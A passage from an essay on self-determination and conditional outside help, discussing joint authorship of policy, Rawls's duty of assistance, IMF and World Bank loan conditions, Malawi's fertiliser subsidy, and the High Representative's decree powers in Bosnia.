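To test the value of self-rule, Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, imagine that a reliable deity offers a society an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws for current social conditions. The society has to decide whether to replace its legislature with the algorithm. They agree that a society as unjust as their own would have weighty reasons to make the change, but they conclude that its citizens would lose a kind of autonomy, the authorship of their shared political life. They argue that the loss cannot be one of equality, because everyone would be equally powerless. It is also not a loss of freedom from coercion if, as they think plausible, only agents can coerce.

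Citizens can jointly author a tax code even though none of them could be its sole author. In the simple case of two people painting a house, each aims that they paint it together, has a plan for part of the work that fits with the other's plan, and is disposed to do that part only if the other seems likely to do enough to make it worthwhile. Lovett and Zuehl call this a joint intention, and when it produces the result in the normal way, both people are authors of the result. They extend the idea to voters who together elect a party to bring in a pension scheme.

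Suppose the town's residents elect councillors who promise piped water, pay a levy because their neighbours are paying it, and after five years get the mediocre system they planned. They are its joint authors. Now suppose the agency builds exactly the system they voted for before they can begin. They have what they wanted, but they did not bring it about. Lovett and Zuehl remark that if a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil people's joint intentions, the outcome may not express those intentions at all. A benevolent outsider can therefore deprive people of joint authorship even when it gives them everything they asked for. If the elected council had hired the agency, the residents could still be authors, because their votes would have helped to cause the work.

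One objection is that a citizen with one vote among 300 million is hardly an author of anything. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a citizen's authorship depends on how much the shared intention contributes to the policy, and that sharing an intention with millions does not reduce its effect and, if anything, is what makes it effective. But millions of people may vote for the same party without having a plan in common, and some may hardly know what it proposes. Lovett (2020) argued that if citizens are as ignorant, irrational and malleable as many political scientists believe, they cannot enjoy this part of democracy's value, and Lovett and Zuehl accept the point. The argument is therefore more convincing for a town's water than for a national budget. Lovett and Zuehl also expect joint authorship to be easier in smaller communities, which usually contain less disagreement.

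The joint authorship account also protects fewer kinds of community. If elders govern a village and the villagers could easily remove them, the villagers are joint authors of that arrangement but not of the elders' decisions. An agency that bypassed the elders on a water scheme would therefore take less from the villagers than from residents who had voted for a scheme themselves.

### Rawls's duty of assistance

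In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to maintain just or decent institutions. (A decent society, in his sense, need not be liberal, but it is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members.) The duty ends once the people can manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally, even if it is still relatively poor.

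Rawls tied the cut-off for assistance to institutions because he thought a society could be well ordered without being wealthy. He compared the duty to assist with saving for later generations, which is required only until just institutions are secure. Assistance is meant to make a people free to run its own affairs, and a free people is responsible for the results. He also thought a country's prosperity depended more on its political culture than on its natural resources, which made it easier for him to hold peoples responsible for their wealth. He warned helpers against paternalism and opposed liberal governments paying decent peoples to become more liberal.

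Rawls defended the cut-off by imagining two liberal or decent countries with the same population and wealth. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich as the second. Rawls gave no figures, so suppose that both start with an income of $10,000 per person. The first country saves 30 percent and grows by 3 percent a year, while the second saves 15 percent and grows by 1 percent. At first, people in the industrialising country have less to spend, $7,000 each against $8,500, and their spending takes about ten years to catch up. After 35 years, income per person is about $28,100 in the first country and $14,200 in the second.

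Under Rawls's duty of assistance, the industrial country owes nothing, since both peoples could manage their own affairs from the start. A duty to keep equalising incomes indefinitely would cost each of its residents about $7,000 in year 35, a quarter of their income. If both economies kept growing at the same rates, the cost would be about $7,300 the next year and keep rising. People who had gone without in the early years would be paying people who had not. Rawls found this unacceptable and used the example against the kind of global principles Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had proposed.

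Cosmopolitans object that individuals, not countries, have incomes to live on. A girl born in the slower country in year 10 never voted for a leisurely life, but at 25, in year 35, she can expect about half the income of a woman born on the same day across the border. Rawls could answer that children everywhere inherit the results of their parents' choices, and that a people can hardly be responsible for its affairs if others always make up the difference. But his theory of justice within a society does not let children simply bear those results. It demands fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He declined to apply these principles across borders because his concern there was whether societies are just, not how well off their individual members are compared with foreigners.

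A more modest cosmopolitan might ask the industrial country to pay for the girl's schooling and give nothing to the adults who chose the slower life. That duty would also have a cut-off, but a higher one than Rawls's. So the example is good evidence against endless equalisation, but it does not show that help should stop exactly where Rawls says.

The richer country may still offer help after its duty to do so has ended. Under Rawls's argument, the water agency may likewise make an offer to a town that already manages its own affairs, and the council may accept it.

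### Dissenters who pay for the group's independence

The girl in the slower country is one of many people who may be harmed by choices made in their name. Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, requires liberals who would defend such choices to show that national self-determination is necessary to protect individuals' fundamental rights. The remedial theory, as he calls it, meets this condition by allowing secession only when a state seriously and persistently violates human rights and there is no other solution. An outside agency that respected everyone's rights would give no grounds for such a remedy, so someone who accepts only remedial claims to self-determination has little reason to side with the town council.

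The four accounts recognise more claims than that, but they share a problem about who benefits. Suppose 300 of the town's 1,000 households vote for the agency at every election, lose, and wait the same five years for water as everyone else. For Margalit and Raz, the group's standing matters because it helps individuals, but these households may not identify with the town. On Altman and Wellman's view, the households have no complaint if their rights are secure, and a group could even choose a non-democratic government without wronging the members who wanted democracy. Stilz argues that people who preferred colonial rule still gain from independence because it reduces unrest and repression. That is a real benefit in a colony, but a peaceful town has little unrest to reduce.

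Lovett and Zuehl admit that persistent minorities enjoy relatively little of the value of self-government. People who lose only sometimes get more of it, because policies from when they won are often still in force. Losers may also agree with the majority about the general shape of policy. Britons who dispute whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may all want it to exist, in which case they share authorship of its existence. Similarly, the 300 households may want a public water system under the council and object only to the delay. If they reject the whole arrangement, they bear as much of the burden as their neighbours and get almost none of the authorship.

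This partly explains why a majority of neighbours may decide for a dissenter when a better-equipped outsider may not. Unlike the agency, the neighbours have given her a vote, need to persuade people like her at the next election, and will drink the same water. That is a good reason to prefer the council if she might be in the majority next time. A member of a permanent minority has much less reason to prefer it, and might get both better water and a fairer hearing from the agency.

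Still, none of these philosophers lets the group treat its dissenters however it likes. Margalit and Raz make the right to independence conditional on the new state's being likely to respect its inhabitants' fundamental interests. They also require the right motives, so Katanga, a mineral-rich province of the Congo, could not secede merely to keep its uranium. Stilz would give scattered minorities special representation or accommodate them on matters they care about intensely. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the view that self-government loses its value when people use it for objectionable ends. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong* raises a broader doubt about whether self-determination can give even a legitimate state a right to commit injustices. If it could, the article adds, the right would extend at most to injustices against the state's own citizens, so this limit would not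 protect dissenters, who are citizens too.

An agency that respects the council can sometimes help the 300 households without overruling anyone, by offering them tanks or a temporary supply, as long as the council's scheme can survive without those households as customers.

### How much loss is too much

Suppose the council's plan would lead to ten more cases of serious illness a year than the agency's. The residents might reasonably accept that. If it led to a hundred more, some of them fatal, many people would want the agency to step in.

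Under Altman and Wellman's threshold, outsiders must respect a state's decisions if, and only if, it adequately protects human rights. If ten extra cases of illness are compatible with adequate protection and a hundred are not, then at some point in between, one more case would take the council from full authority to none. Sharp lines are accepted in law, as with the age of majority, but someone still has to draw this one, and the theory doesn't specify a number. Rawls's threshold marks the point at which others stop owing help, so it doesn't settle when the agency may override a council that refuses.

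Stilz combines a threshold with a weight. Below minimal justice, the community's claim gives way. Above it, the claim must be weighed against other considerations, including instability and the interests of other people. Margalit and Raz also give weight to self-government. They rank a people's interest in its group's self-respect and prosperity among the most vital human interests, worth satisfying "even at a considerable cost to other interests", but they also set minimum conditions for the right to decide. Lovett and Zuehl give only a weight. They think joint authorship is worth having and that perfect justice would be a weighty reason to give it up, but they do not say how unjust a society would have to be before it should hand lawmaking to the algorithm.

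Weights avoid the sudden drop at a threshold, but a weight described only as "considerable" or "moderate" cannot be compared with ten cases of illness a year. Village experiments have measured some of the losses from local choice, though no measurement can show by itself that a loss is too large. A defender could fairly reply that nobody has worked out how many illnesses would justify breaking a promise either, and promises still bind. Even a rough weight supports some comparisons. Dry days do less to justify a takeover than deaths, because the town can make up for them later. A loss to the people who voted for it is easier to defend than a loss to their children. The agency needs a stronger case for running the system indefinitely than for a single season of emergency work. It must also count only the harm it could not prevent by less intrusive means. If the council would accept free chlorine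 while it lays its own pipes, and this would prevent most of the extra illness, only the remaining cases could justify taking over.

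## World Bank and IMF loans with policy conditions

A government that runs out of foreign currency cannot pay for imported fuel or medicine, and few private lenders will lend to it at a rate it can afford. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) exists largely to lend to governments in this position. The World Bank lends for longer-term development, either for specific projects such as roads or directly to a government's budget. Both ask for policy changes in return for loans that aren't tied to a specific project, and these loans are probably the best-studied form of conditional help. In the year to April 2026 the IMF provided $40 billion to 18 countries, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

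Borrowing countries are members of the World Bank and the IMF and have votes in both, so neither lender is wholly an outsider. But votes roughly follow economic weight. The United States holds about 16 percent of the votes at the IMF, enough to block the most important decisions, while Malawi holds far less than 1 percent, which does not make the IMF answerable to Malawi's parliament.

### From the letter of intent to the last instalment

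IMF staff and the government negotiate a programme, which the government then presents as its own proposal in a letter of intent. The IMF's guide to conditionality gives the borrower "primary responsibility" for choosing and designing the policies. The IMF pays most loans in instalments, and its Executive Board reviews progress. Some of the policies are *prior actions*, steps the government takes before the Board approves the loan or completes a review.

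At each review the Board looks at two main kinds of condition. *Quantitative performance criteria* are numerical targets for things the government can control, such as a ceiling on its borrowing from the central bank. If the government misses one, the Board may grant a *waiver* when it believes the programme will still succeed. *Structural benchmarks* are reforms that are often hard to express as a number, such as a plan to restructure the banks. Missing one requires no waiver, but the Board considers it in its overall judgment. The World Bank's budget loans are simpler because the Bank usually pays once the government has completed an agreed list of prior actions. The Bank's leverage over later reforms comes from the prospect of another loan.

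The IMF is often more forgiving than this system of conditions suggests. Liberia missed the original deadline for all six structural benchmarks that applied at its latest review. It completed three of them late and one as a prior action, and left two undone. The Board still released about $50 million on 28 September 2026, as allAfrica reported in *Liberia*. The Board was stricter with Sri Lanka. The country's government and IMF staff had reached agreement by April 2026, but the Board would not consider the case until Sri Lanka had completed two prior actions, according to Farzan (2026) in *IMF Board Decision on Sri Lanka Expected by June*.

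Conditions also differ in how much they leave to the borrower. The IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, in force since 2002, allow it to require either a result or a particular action. A ceiling on the budget deficit is a result, and parliament can still decide whether to meet it by taxing beer or cutting military spending. A requirement to abolish a particular subsidy may save the same amount of money, but it leaves the community much less to decide.

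### Room to refuse

No government has to borrow from the IMF, but one with three weeks of reserves left may have little choice, because without a loan the country will soon have to stop importing things that people need.

The IMF's approval can also bring a country far more money than the IMF itself lends. Ukraine's current IMF programme is for $8.1 billion, part of an external financing package of $136.5 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Reforms and financing assurances from partners are prerequisites for receiving EFF tranche*. The IMF's European director described the reforms it wanted as vital for securing money from other donors too, so a Ukrainian parliament that rejected them would risk much more than the IMF's loan. The Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, likewise expects a debtor to have an IMF programme before it will reschedule the debtor's debts.

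A defender of the IMF can reply that it did not cause the shortage. Without the IMF, the country would still have three weeks of reserves and one fewer lender to ask, so the loan only adds an option. This reply is strong when a drought or the government's own spending caused the crisis. It is weaker when other lenders hold back because the IMF has, since its refusal then deprives the country of loans it might otherwise have received. The reply also does not answer the complaint about leverage. A doctor would be wrong to demand an injured man's vote before treating him, even if she did not cause his injury.

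In a referendum on 5 July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the terms proposed by the country's creditors, including the IMF. But the banks were shut and the government had nowhere else to borrow, so eight days later it accepted terms that were at least as strict. Nobody had suspended Greek institutions, and the referendum was free, but voters could not get the outcome they had voted for. A country that applies to join the European Union also accepts a long list of conditions, but it can usually delay joining.

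### Whether lenders can buy reform

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000), both then at the World Bank, tested whether governments do what they promise, as one would expect if conditions have such force. Structural adjustment meant the reforms that lenders promoted from the 1980s, among them lower deficits, freer trade and the sale of state companies. Dollar and Svensson studied more than 200 of the Bank's adjustment programmes, each of which the Bank's own evaluation department had judged on whether it met its objectives. They then compared two sets of possible explanations for the results. The first was politics in the borrowing country, such as whether the government had been elected, how long it had held power and how unstable the country was. The second was the Bank's effort, including the staff time spent on preparation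 and supervision and the number of conditions it set.

The political facts alone correctly predicted about three in four outcomes. Programmes succeeded more often under elected governments, and less often in unstable countries or under long-serving leaders. Failed programmes had received more supervision, but this doesn't show that supervision did harm, because the Bank sends more staff to programmes that are already going wrong. To account for this, Dollar and Svensson predicted the Bank's effort from circumstances outside the programme's own progress, and found that the predicted effort was not associated with either success or failure.

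This design does not fully solve the problem that countries borrow when they are already in trouble. Every country in the sample had taken a loan, so the study compares borrowers that reformed with borrowers that did not, and it cannot show what either would have done without the money. It gives stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that extra conditions and closer supervision seem to do little to make a government reform once it has signed.

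In *What Did Structural Adjustment Adjust?*, Easterly (2005), a former World Bank economist, ranked countries by the number of adjustment loans they received from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999. None of the 20 countries with the most loans both grew at a reasonable rate and kept all its major policy distortions, such as high inflation or an overvalued currency, under control. About half of the recipients had severe distortions, regardless of how many loans they had taken.

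Countries often seek these loans because their economies are already in trouble, so poor results among borrowers do not by themselves show that the loans failed. Easterly partly addresses this problem by studying repeat borrowers, because bad luck can explain a first loan more easily than a twelfth, and the earlier loans were supposed to remove the need for later ones. But some countries have chronic problems that could lead them to borrow repeatedly. Easterly therefore also used instrumental variables. This method finds a factor that affects how many loans a country gets but does not affect its policies in any other way, then studies only the variation in lending that the factor produces. He found no positive effect of the loans on policy or growth. This finding depends on the instruments being valid, and factors that affect policy only through lending are hard to find.

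Both studies weaken the usual justification for leverage, that it produces good policies the country would otherwise lack. If domestic politics mostly determines whether a government reforms, the lender intrudes on the community's choices and achieves little by it. Neither study shows that a government's refusal to reform was wise, since a leader may ignore the conditions to keep paying his relatives.

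### Conditions and social outcomes

The sociologists Alexander Kentikelenis and Thomas Stubbs and their co-authors have done the most to document what the IMF's conditions contain. In *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) extracted 55,465 separate conditions from the Fund's loan agreements with 131 countries. They found that the IMF had been adding conditions again after 2008 and had brought back kinds of reform it claimed to have given up.

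In *The Impact of IMF Conditionality on Government Health Expenditure*, Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2017) used part of this material to study 16 West African countries from 1995 to 2014. Each additional binding condition was associated with a fall of about 0.25 percent in government health spending per person (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.44 percent). If the effect is additive, 20 more conditions would mean roughly 5 percent less spending, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 percent. They also read the programme documents to see how this happened, and found that limits on public wages, for example, had kept health ministries from hiring doctors and nurses.

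To account for borrowers already being in trouble, they compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for economic and demographic changes and for whatever leads countries into IMF programmes. Later work by the same group uses a bolder method, which Stubbs and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Evaluate the Effects of IMF Conditionality*. When many countries borrow at once, the IMF's resources are stretched and it tends to impose more conditions on everybody. That pressure comes from outside any one borrower, and it should matter most for countries that usually receive many conditions. The group combines this pressure with each country's usual number of conditions to isolate changes in conditions that the borrower's own crisis did not cause. Using methods of this kind, Forster, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and Health Equity*, studied up to 137 developing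 countries between 1980 and 2014 and found that adjustment reforms reduced access to health care and raised the death rate of newborn babies.

The weak point is that many countries borrow at once when the world economy is doing badly. If these downturns also hurt frequent borrowers more for reasons unrelated to the loan conditions, they caused some of the damage attributed to the conditions.

The IMF's own evaluators have reached milder conclusions. According to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2003), they found that its programmes were not associated with lower public spending on health and education than a country would otherwise have had, although they could not conclude that the most vulnerable were protected. This does not necessarily contradict Stubbs and colleagues, who counted conditions, while the evaluators looked at whether a country was in a programme at all. An average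 programme might leave health spending alone while an unusually demanding one cut it. A second evaluation found no consistent bias towards excessive austerity, according to *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2021). Opinion outside the Fund is, on balance, less favourable. *Adjustment without Accumulation* (Rinner, Gallagher and Ray, 2026) summarises the research as finding, with exceptions, limited economic success and ambiguous to negative social effects.

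If the more pessimistic studies are right, the instrumental claim already gives lenders a reason to hold back, and one can object to a policy that causes infant deaths without a theory of self-rule. Cases are harder when nobody can be sure who is right about the policy.

### Malawi's fertiliser

Most Malawian families grow maize on small plots of depleted soil, and fertiliser can raise their yields substantially if they can afford it. From the 1980s the World Bank and other donors pressed the government to cut its fertiliser subsidies because they were expensive, often reached better-off farmers, and made it hard for private traders to compete. Malawi ended general subsidies in the mid-1990s. When it later began giving small free packs of seed and fertiliser to every smallholder, donors pressed it to give them to fewer people.

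After a drought, Malawi's 2005 maize harvest was only about 1.2 million tonnes, and almost 5 million of the country's 13 million people needed emergency food, as Dugger (2007) reported for the *New York Times* in *Ending Famine, Simply by Ignoring the Experts*. That year the new president, Bingu wa Mutharika, restored a large subsidy that let families with a coupon buy a bag of fertiliser for roughly a third of its market price. Chinsinga (2007), in *Reclaiming Policy Space*, stresses parliament's role. Mutharika led a minority government, and opposition parties that had also campaigned on cheap fertiliser pushed him towards a broader scheme than he had planned. Their involvement made the subsidy about as close to a community decision as a national budget measure can be.

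According to official figures, the next two harvests were about 2.7 million and 3.4 million tonnes. Malawi exported maize to Zimbabwe, and the international press reported the story as a defeat for the donors' economists.

Researchers later questioned the official harvest figures. Dorward and Chirwa (2011), in *The Malawi Agricultural Input Subsidy Programme*, noted that maize became very expensive in early 2008, which is odd if the country had just produced far more than it could eat. Jerven (2014), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Statistics and Input Subsidies*, compared the official figure for 2006–07 with an agricultural census of the same season, which gave 2.1 million tonnes, about 60 percent of the official number. Comparing the census figure with the 1.2 million tonnes reported for 2005 would not give a reliable growth rate, because the 2005 figure came from the ministry's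 system and might also be wrong. The rains had also been good, and some of the subsidised fertiliser replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought anyway. Ricker-Gilbert, Jayne and Chirwa (2011), in *Subsidies and Crowding Out*, estimated that each subsidised kilogram displaced 0.22 kilograms of commercial sales. The subsidy very likely raised production, but nobody knows by how much, or whether spending the same money on roads would have done more good.

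The episode is therefore poor evidence that local governments know best, but it suggests that the donors were not the fully competent helpers of the water example. They were confident about a question that the data could not settle even afterwards. The question was also partly about priorities. Subsidising fertiliser favours people who farm over people who need a clinic or a paved road, and it means accepting a larger bill when world prices rise. Malawians would pay that bill and live with the neglected roads, and they could vote the president out if they disliked the result. In 2009 they re-elected him with about two-thirds of the vote.

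Malawi's government did this without breaking with its lenders. The IMF approved a new loan in August 2005, just before the first subsidised planting, and the country received large debt relief a year later. The government paid for the first year's scheme from its own budget, although aid supplied much of that budget, and some donors helped fund later years. This suggests a workable arrangement in which donors may argue against a subsidy and decline to fund it, and a lender may insist on a limit for the total deficit. But if they make other help depend on abolishing the subsidy, they are using the country's need to impose a policy that they have not persuaded its parliament to adopt.

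### The lenders' reasons

A lender that wants its money back is clearly entitled to set some terms. The IMF also argues that repayment keeps money available for the next member in trouble, so a lenient loan to one country is partly at the expense of others. The need for repayment justifies limiting borrowing and requiring honest accounts. It is a weaker justification for requiring detailed reforms, because countries nearly always repay the IMF before other creditors, knowing they may need it again.

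Conditions can also strengthen people inside the country who already want the reform. A finance minister who cannot persuade her colleagues to accept a smaller deficit can tell them that the IMF requires it. Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, describes how Uruguay's president turned to the IMF in 1990, though he had little need for the money, because an agreement would give his opponents more to lose by blocking his budget. This fits Dollar and Svensson's finding that domestic politics decides the outcome, with the lender making the difference when the two sides are already closely matched. But the president's opponents were elected too, and a loan that helps one branch of government bypass another is hard to reconcile with respect for a country's institutions unless voters can later hold somebody responsible. Christian Aid, a British charity, observes that governments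 and the IMF tend to blame each other when the public complains about austerity.

The most serious argument concerns rulers who do not speak for their citizens. As McMahan said of wars, a government that wrongs its people cannot shelter behind a right that it supposedly shares with them. A dictator who borrows also leaves the debt to people who never agreed to it, so a lender that asks no questions is hardly neutral. Some campaigners accordingly want more conditions. Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* (2026) calls for "more ambitious and enforceable" measures against corruption. (Donors who distrust a government may also avoid it altogether, as many did in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake.)

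The argument supports some loan conditions much better than others. In Liberia, officials declare their assets, but nobody may publish the declarations without a court's permission, and the IMF wants that law changed. Publishing the declarations would help citizens judge their rulers for themselves, whereas a condition that sets the price of electricity would not, even if the price is right.

This argument applies most strongly to unelected governments, but Dollar and Svensson found that programmes succeed less often under them. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief from Boston University, reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with easier terms, so a dictator allied with those shareholders may avoid strict conditions.

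### Country ownership after 2005

By the early 2000s lenders had largely accepted that loans could not produce reform when governments did not want it. In March 2005 more than 90 countries endorsed the *Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness*, which made "ownership" its first principle. This meant that recipient governments would lead their own development policies, and donors would draw their conditions from those policies whenever possible. The World Bank would rate whether each country's development strategy was good enough to count towards the ownership target, which gave a lender some say over what ownership meant. *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (OECD, 2011) reports that donors and recipients had met one of the declaration's 13 targets by 2010.

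The declaration values ownership for its results, as its title suggests, and so does the IMF. One lesson the IMF drew from its previous review of conditionality was that programmes had tended to do best where the authorities had strong ownership of them (IMF 2019). This instrumental argument gives the lender a reason to persuade a reluctant government and to design a programme that ministers can accept, but no reason to respect a government that has understood the advice and prefers something worse.

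It is also hard to tell whether a government owns a programme or has merely signed it. Rana (2026) reported in *PM rolls out governance reforms under IMF lens* that Pakistan's prime minister launched a 142-point plan for better government on the last day of 2025, "taking ownership" of an agenda responding to an IMF report on corruption. He may have been sincere, but a minister who needed the next loan instalment would have said the same. In Malawi, the IMF's representative said in July 2026 that any new loan would prioritise reforms in the National Economic Recovery Plan, according to Nation Online's *IMF signals reform focus in next deal* (2026). That plan may reflect what Malawians want, or what its drafters expected the IMF to finance.

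Compliance figures suggest that many governments carry out the reforms a loan requires but go no further. The IMF's latest review, concluded in September 2026, covered 132 programmes approved from 2018 to 2024. Geo News' *Making stabilisation last* (2026) reports that borrowers met more than 80 percent of the structural conditions, some of them late, but that only 27 percent of reforms planned in successive steps went deeper at each step. Weak administration could explain part of that gap, but a gap is also to be expected if governments see the reforms as the lender's rather than their own.

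The IMF now plans to set fewer and better-chosen conditions, prepare more for shocks, and test strategies that put reforms in a realistic order. Channel Africa reported in *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* that most IMF directors supported early budget cuts or tax rises where feasible, while several warned against making that a general rule, especially for poor or war-damaged countries. Oxfam, in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026), condemned early adjustment as shock therapy whose burden falls on ordinary people. This dispute is mostly about whether the policy works. Even if the directors and Oxfam agreed, a borrower's citizens would still have had no part in the decision.

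Christian Aid comes closer to addressing the question of standing by proposing that the IMF involve many more people in designing programmes, starting with members of parliament. This would help most before a crisis, when legislators could compare several ways of closing a deficit and reject some of them. If they first see the programme when reserves are nearly gone, they will be in the same position as the Greek voters.

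## Bosnia and Herzegovina: laws made by an international official

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a foreign official can pass laws, a power that goes further than the IMF's ability to refuse a government money. The peace agreement reached at Dayton, Ohio, in 1995 ended a war of more than three years between Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. It left a weak central state made up of two largely autonomous entities: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks or Croats. In Annex 10, the parties asked for an international High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the settlement and gave that official the final say on how to interpret it.

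For two years the High Representative could do little except mediate, while paramilitaries terrorised parts of the country and wartime leaders stopped refugees from going home. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that oversees the peace agreement, met in Bonn and welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions. Under these *Bonn powers*, he can impose laws and dismiss officials, including elected ones. New Eastern Europe (2025) argues that the Council added a power that the agreement did not contain. Carlos Westendorp, the Spanish diplomat who first used the powers, reportedly said that they "are not very legal".

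The office began as something close to help on request, although nobody voted on the request. It no longer is, because Bosnian institutions cannot end it. The Council's Steering Board, whose members include the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, appoints the High Representative and decides when the office may close. When he imposes a law, he replaces Bosnia's own lawmakers. But he has at least an arguable legal mandate, and even harsh critics seldom accuse him of wanting land or money. The case therefore comes close to isolating one feature of outside rule, that the people who live under the laws cannot vote the lawmaker out.

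### The property decrees of 1999

In socialist Yugoslavia, many city tenants held an "occupancy right" to a publicly owned flat, which was almost as secure as ownership. During the war, the authorities on each side declared flats abandoned if their tenants had fled, and gave the flats to displaced people, soldiers and supporters from their own side. The Dayton peace agreement promised refugees their homes back. But a Bosniak family from Banja Luka might be living in a Serb family's flat in Sarajevo while the Serb family lived in theirs. Neither city's officials wanted to evict first, and nationalist parties in both cities gained from keeping the populations apart.

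On 14 April 1999 Westendorp decreed that the permanent occupancy rights either entity had issued during and after the war were cancelled and turned into temporary ones. In Republika Srpska he also annulled the court rulings since April 1992 that had taken occupancy rights away from refugees. Other decrees that year extended the deadlines for reclaiming a flat. A Federation law that he amended in July made people wait two years before they could buy a flat that the authorities had declared abandoned.

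Local officials still had to carry out the evictions. In November 1999 the Republika Srpska assembly proclaimed a winter ban on evictions. Westendorp's successor, the Austrian diplomat Wolfgang Petritsch, annulled it. On 7 September 2000 Petritsch removed 15 officials. Twelve of them worked in housing offices or departments, according to *Decisions by the High Representative*, a list that the Office of the High Representative (OHR) published in 2001.

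The decrees and dismissals seem to have worked, at least for returning property. By the end of 2003 local authorities had settled about nine in ten of some 200,000 claims. In 2004 the UN refugee agency counted the millionth return, out of more than two million people who had left their homes. Many families sold the flat they recovered and stayed where they had resettled, so the decrees did less to restore ethnically mixed towns than to return property.

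The objection from self-determination is weak here. The local majorities that resisted the decrees existed partly because armies had driven everyone else out. McMahan's argument about wars also applies to housing, since a town can hardly invoke its residents' right to decide to justify keeping the homes of residents it expelled.

### What the office has decreed

OHR's online archive, *Decisions of the High Representative*, has just over 930 entries, all but 26 of them from August 2014 or earlier. In *Travails of the European Raj*, Knaus and Martin (2003) counted 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002. The archive has no entries between August 2014 and July 2021. The office had once employed more than 700 people, but during that gap a shopkeeper across the road told Kosovo 2.0 that its jeeps now passed once a week at most. Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who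 took over in August 2021, added 25 entries by July 2025, including one correction and two notices.

The 2001 list has 75 entries on removals and suspensions from office, one of which lifts a ban. Another 43 concern the economy, and 22 concern state symbols and constitutional matters. The entries range from the flag and the design of banknotes to the powers of auditors and the telephone code of a single district. One decision of May 1998 set deadlines for uniform number plates. The new plates did not show which entity a driver came from, so people could cross into the other entity with less fear.

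The flag, the licence plates, the banknotes and a single national passport have all lasted. This is limited evidence of acceptance, because the disagreements that stop a parliament from passing a law also stop it from repealing one. Many decrees are also formally temporary. According to OHR, Westendorp's law on the coat of arms was to apply until parliament adopted it in due form. OHR's *HR`s Decisions* records that Schmidt's 2023 law on the memorial to the Srebrenica genocide applies until parliament adopts it "without amendment and with no conditions attached". On those terms, parliament can approve the High Representative's text, but the decree gives it no way to write a different one.

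Other measures failed or never led to a settlement. In 2000 the office began a review of judges and prosecutors that relied on complaints from citizens. The Federation received 572 complaints in 2002 and opened 70 investigations, but only six judges and prosecutors in the whole country lost their jobs. The office then dropped the procedure and made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including judges who had been promised life tenure after an earlier review. A temporary ban on disposing of state property, which Schmidt amended by decree in 2022, has become long-term because parliament has never passed a law to replace it.

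### The argument that decrees weaken politics

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, who ran a think tank called the European Stability Initiative, compared the High Representative to a British governor in nineteenth-century India. They accepted that the early mission had needed some coercive powers to enforce the peace, but objected that the office kept finding new reasons to use them. It used them first against broadcasts that incited violence, then against nationalist parties, then against corruption, and eventually in tax collection and the regulation of business.

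They thought the dismissal of the mayor of Drvar, a small town in the west, was a turning point. Mile Marčeta, an elected Serb who was not a nationalist, campaigned for refugees of every group to return. Croat extremists beat him badly in April 1998. International field officers then came to find him too visible and too impatient with their slow progress, and they lobbied against him. In the summer of 1999 the High Representative and another international mission issued an "arbitration award" that praised his contribution to refugee return but replaced him as mayor, on the grounds that the attack and continuing threats kept him from his daily duties. The High Representative's list of removals does not include him, so the office's archive may understate how often it displaced elected officials.

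Marčeta could not appeal to any independent body. The Constitutional Court had more control over imposed laws, since it ruled in 2000 that it could review them like laws made by parliament. But when it found in 2006 that dismissed officials lacked an effective remedy, the High Representative barred domestic proceedings that challenged his decisions.

The argument about political capacity rests mainly on the elections of 11 November 2000. The Alliance for Change, a coalition of parties not organised by nationality, came to power with open support from foreign governments. If nationalist obstruction had been the reason for the decrees, they should have stopped then. But 12 decisions in the archive are dated the day after the vote, on subjects from a state court to units of measurement, and the office gave the incoming politicians a list of further laws to pass within a hundred days. Key parties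 in the coalition had by then learned to use the office. They said they would form a government only if the office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic questions, and one of them made a written demand for penalties against obstructive politicians.

Several of the decrees of 12 November concerned pensions, which show why a party might want the High Representative to impose a law. A deputy who votes for a law that reduces pension spending loses pensioners' votes. If the High Representative imposes it, the deputy can denounce the law and still have a pension fund that pays out. Voters then learn little about what their parties would do in power, and the parties get no practice in making a bargain and defending it. Knaus and Martin's argument is similar to Mill's view that a people becomes capable of self-government by struggling for it, although they cite Mill mostly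 as an East India Company official who defended benevolent despotism.

They wanted to keep emergency powers but limit them to something like those of the dictator in ancient Rome, whom the Senate appointed for a particular danger and for at most six months. The conditions for a dismissal would be concrete enough for anyone to check, and somebody other than the High Representative would enforce them. An independent commission, ideally including elected Bosnian legislators, would review past dismissals and imposed laws.

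### The replies

Defenders of the office, who include former High Representatives, answer that deadlocked parties would not have produced a common currency, shared number plates or the return of refugees. Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who held the post from 2002 to 2006, went further in *What I Learned in Bosnia*. He wrote that the international mission had made democracy its highest priority and measured it by the number of elections, which wearied voters and slowed the fight against organised crime and corruption. He thought courts and honest police should have come first.

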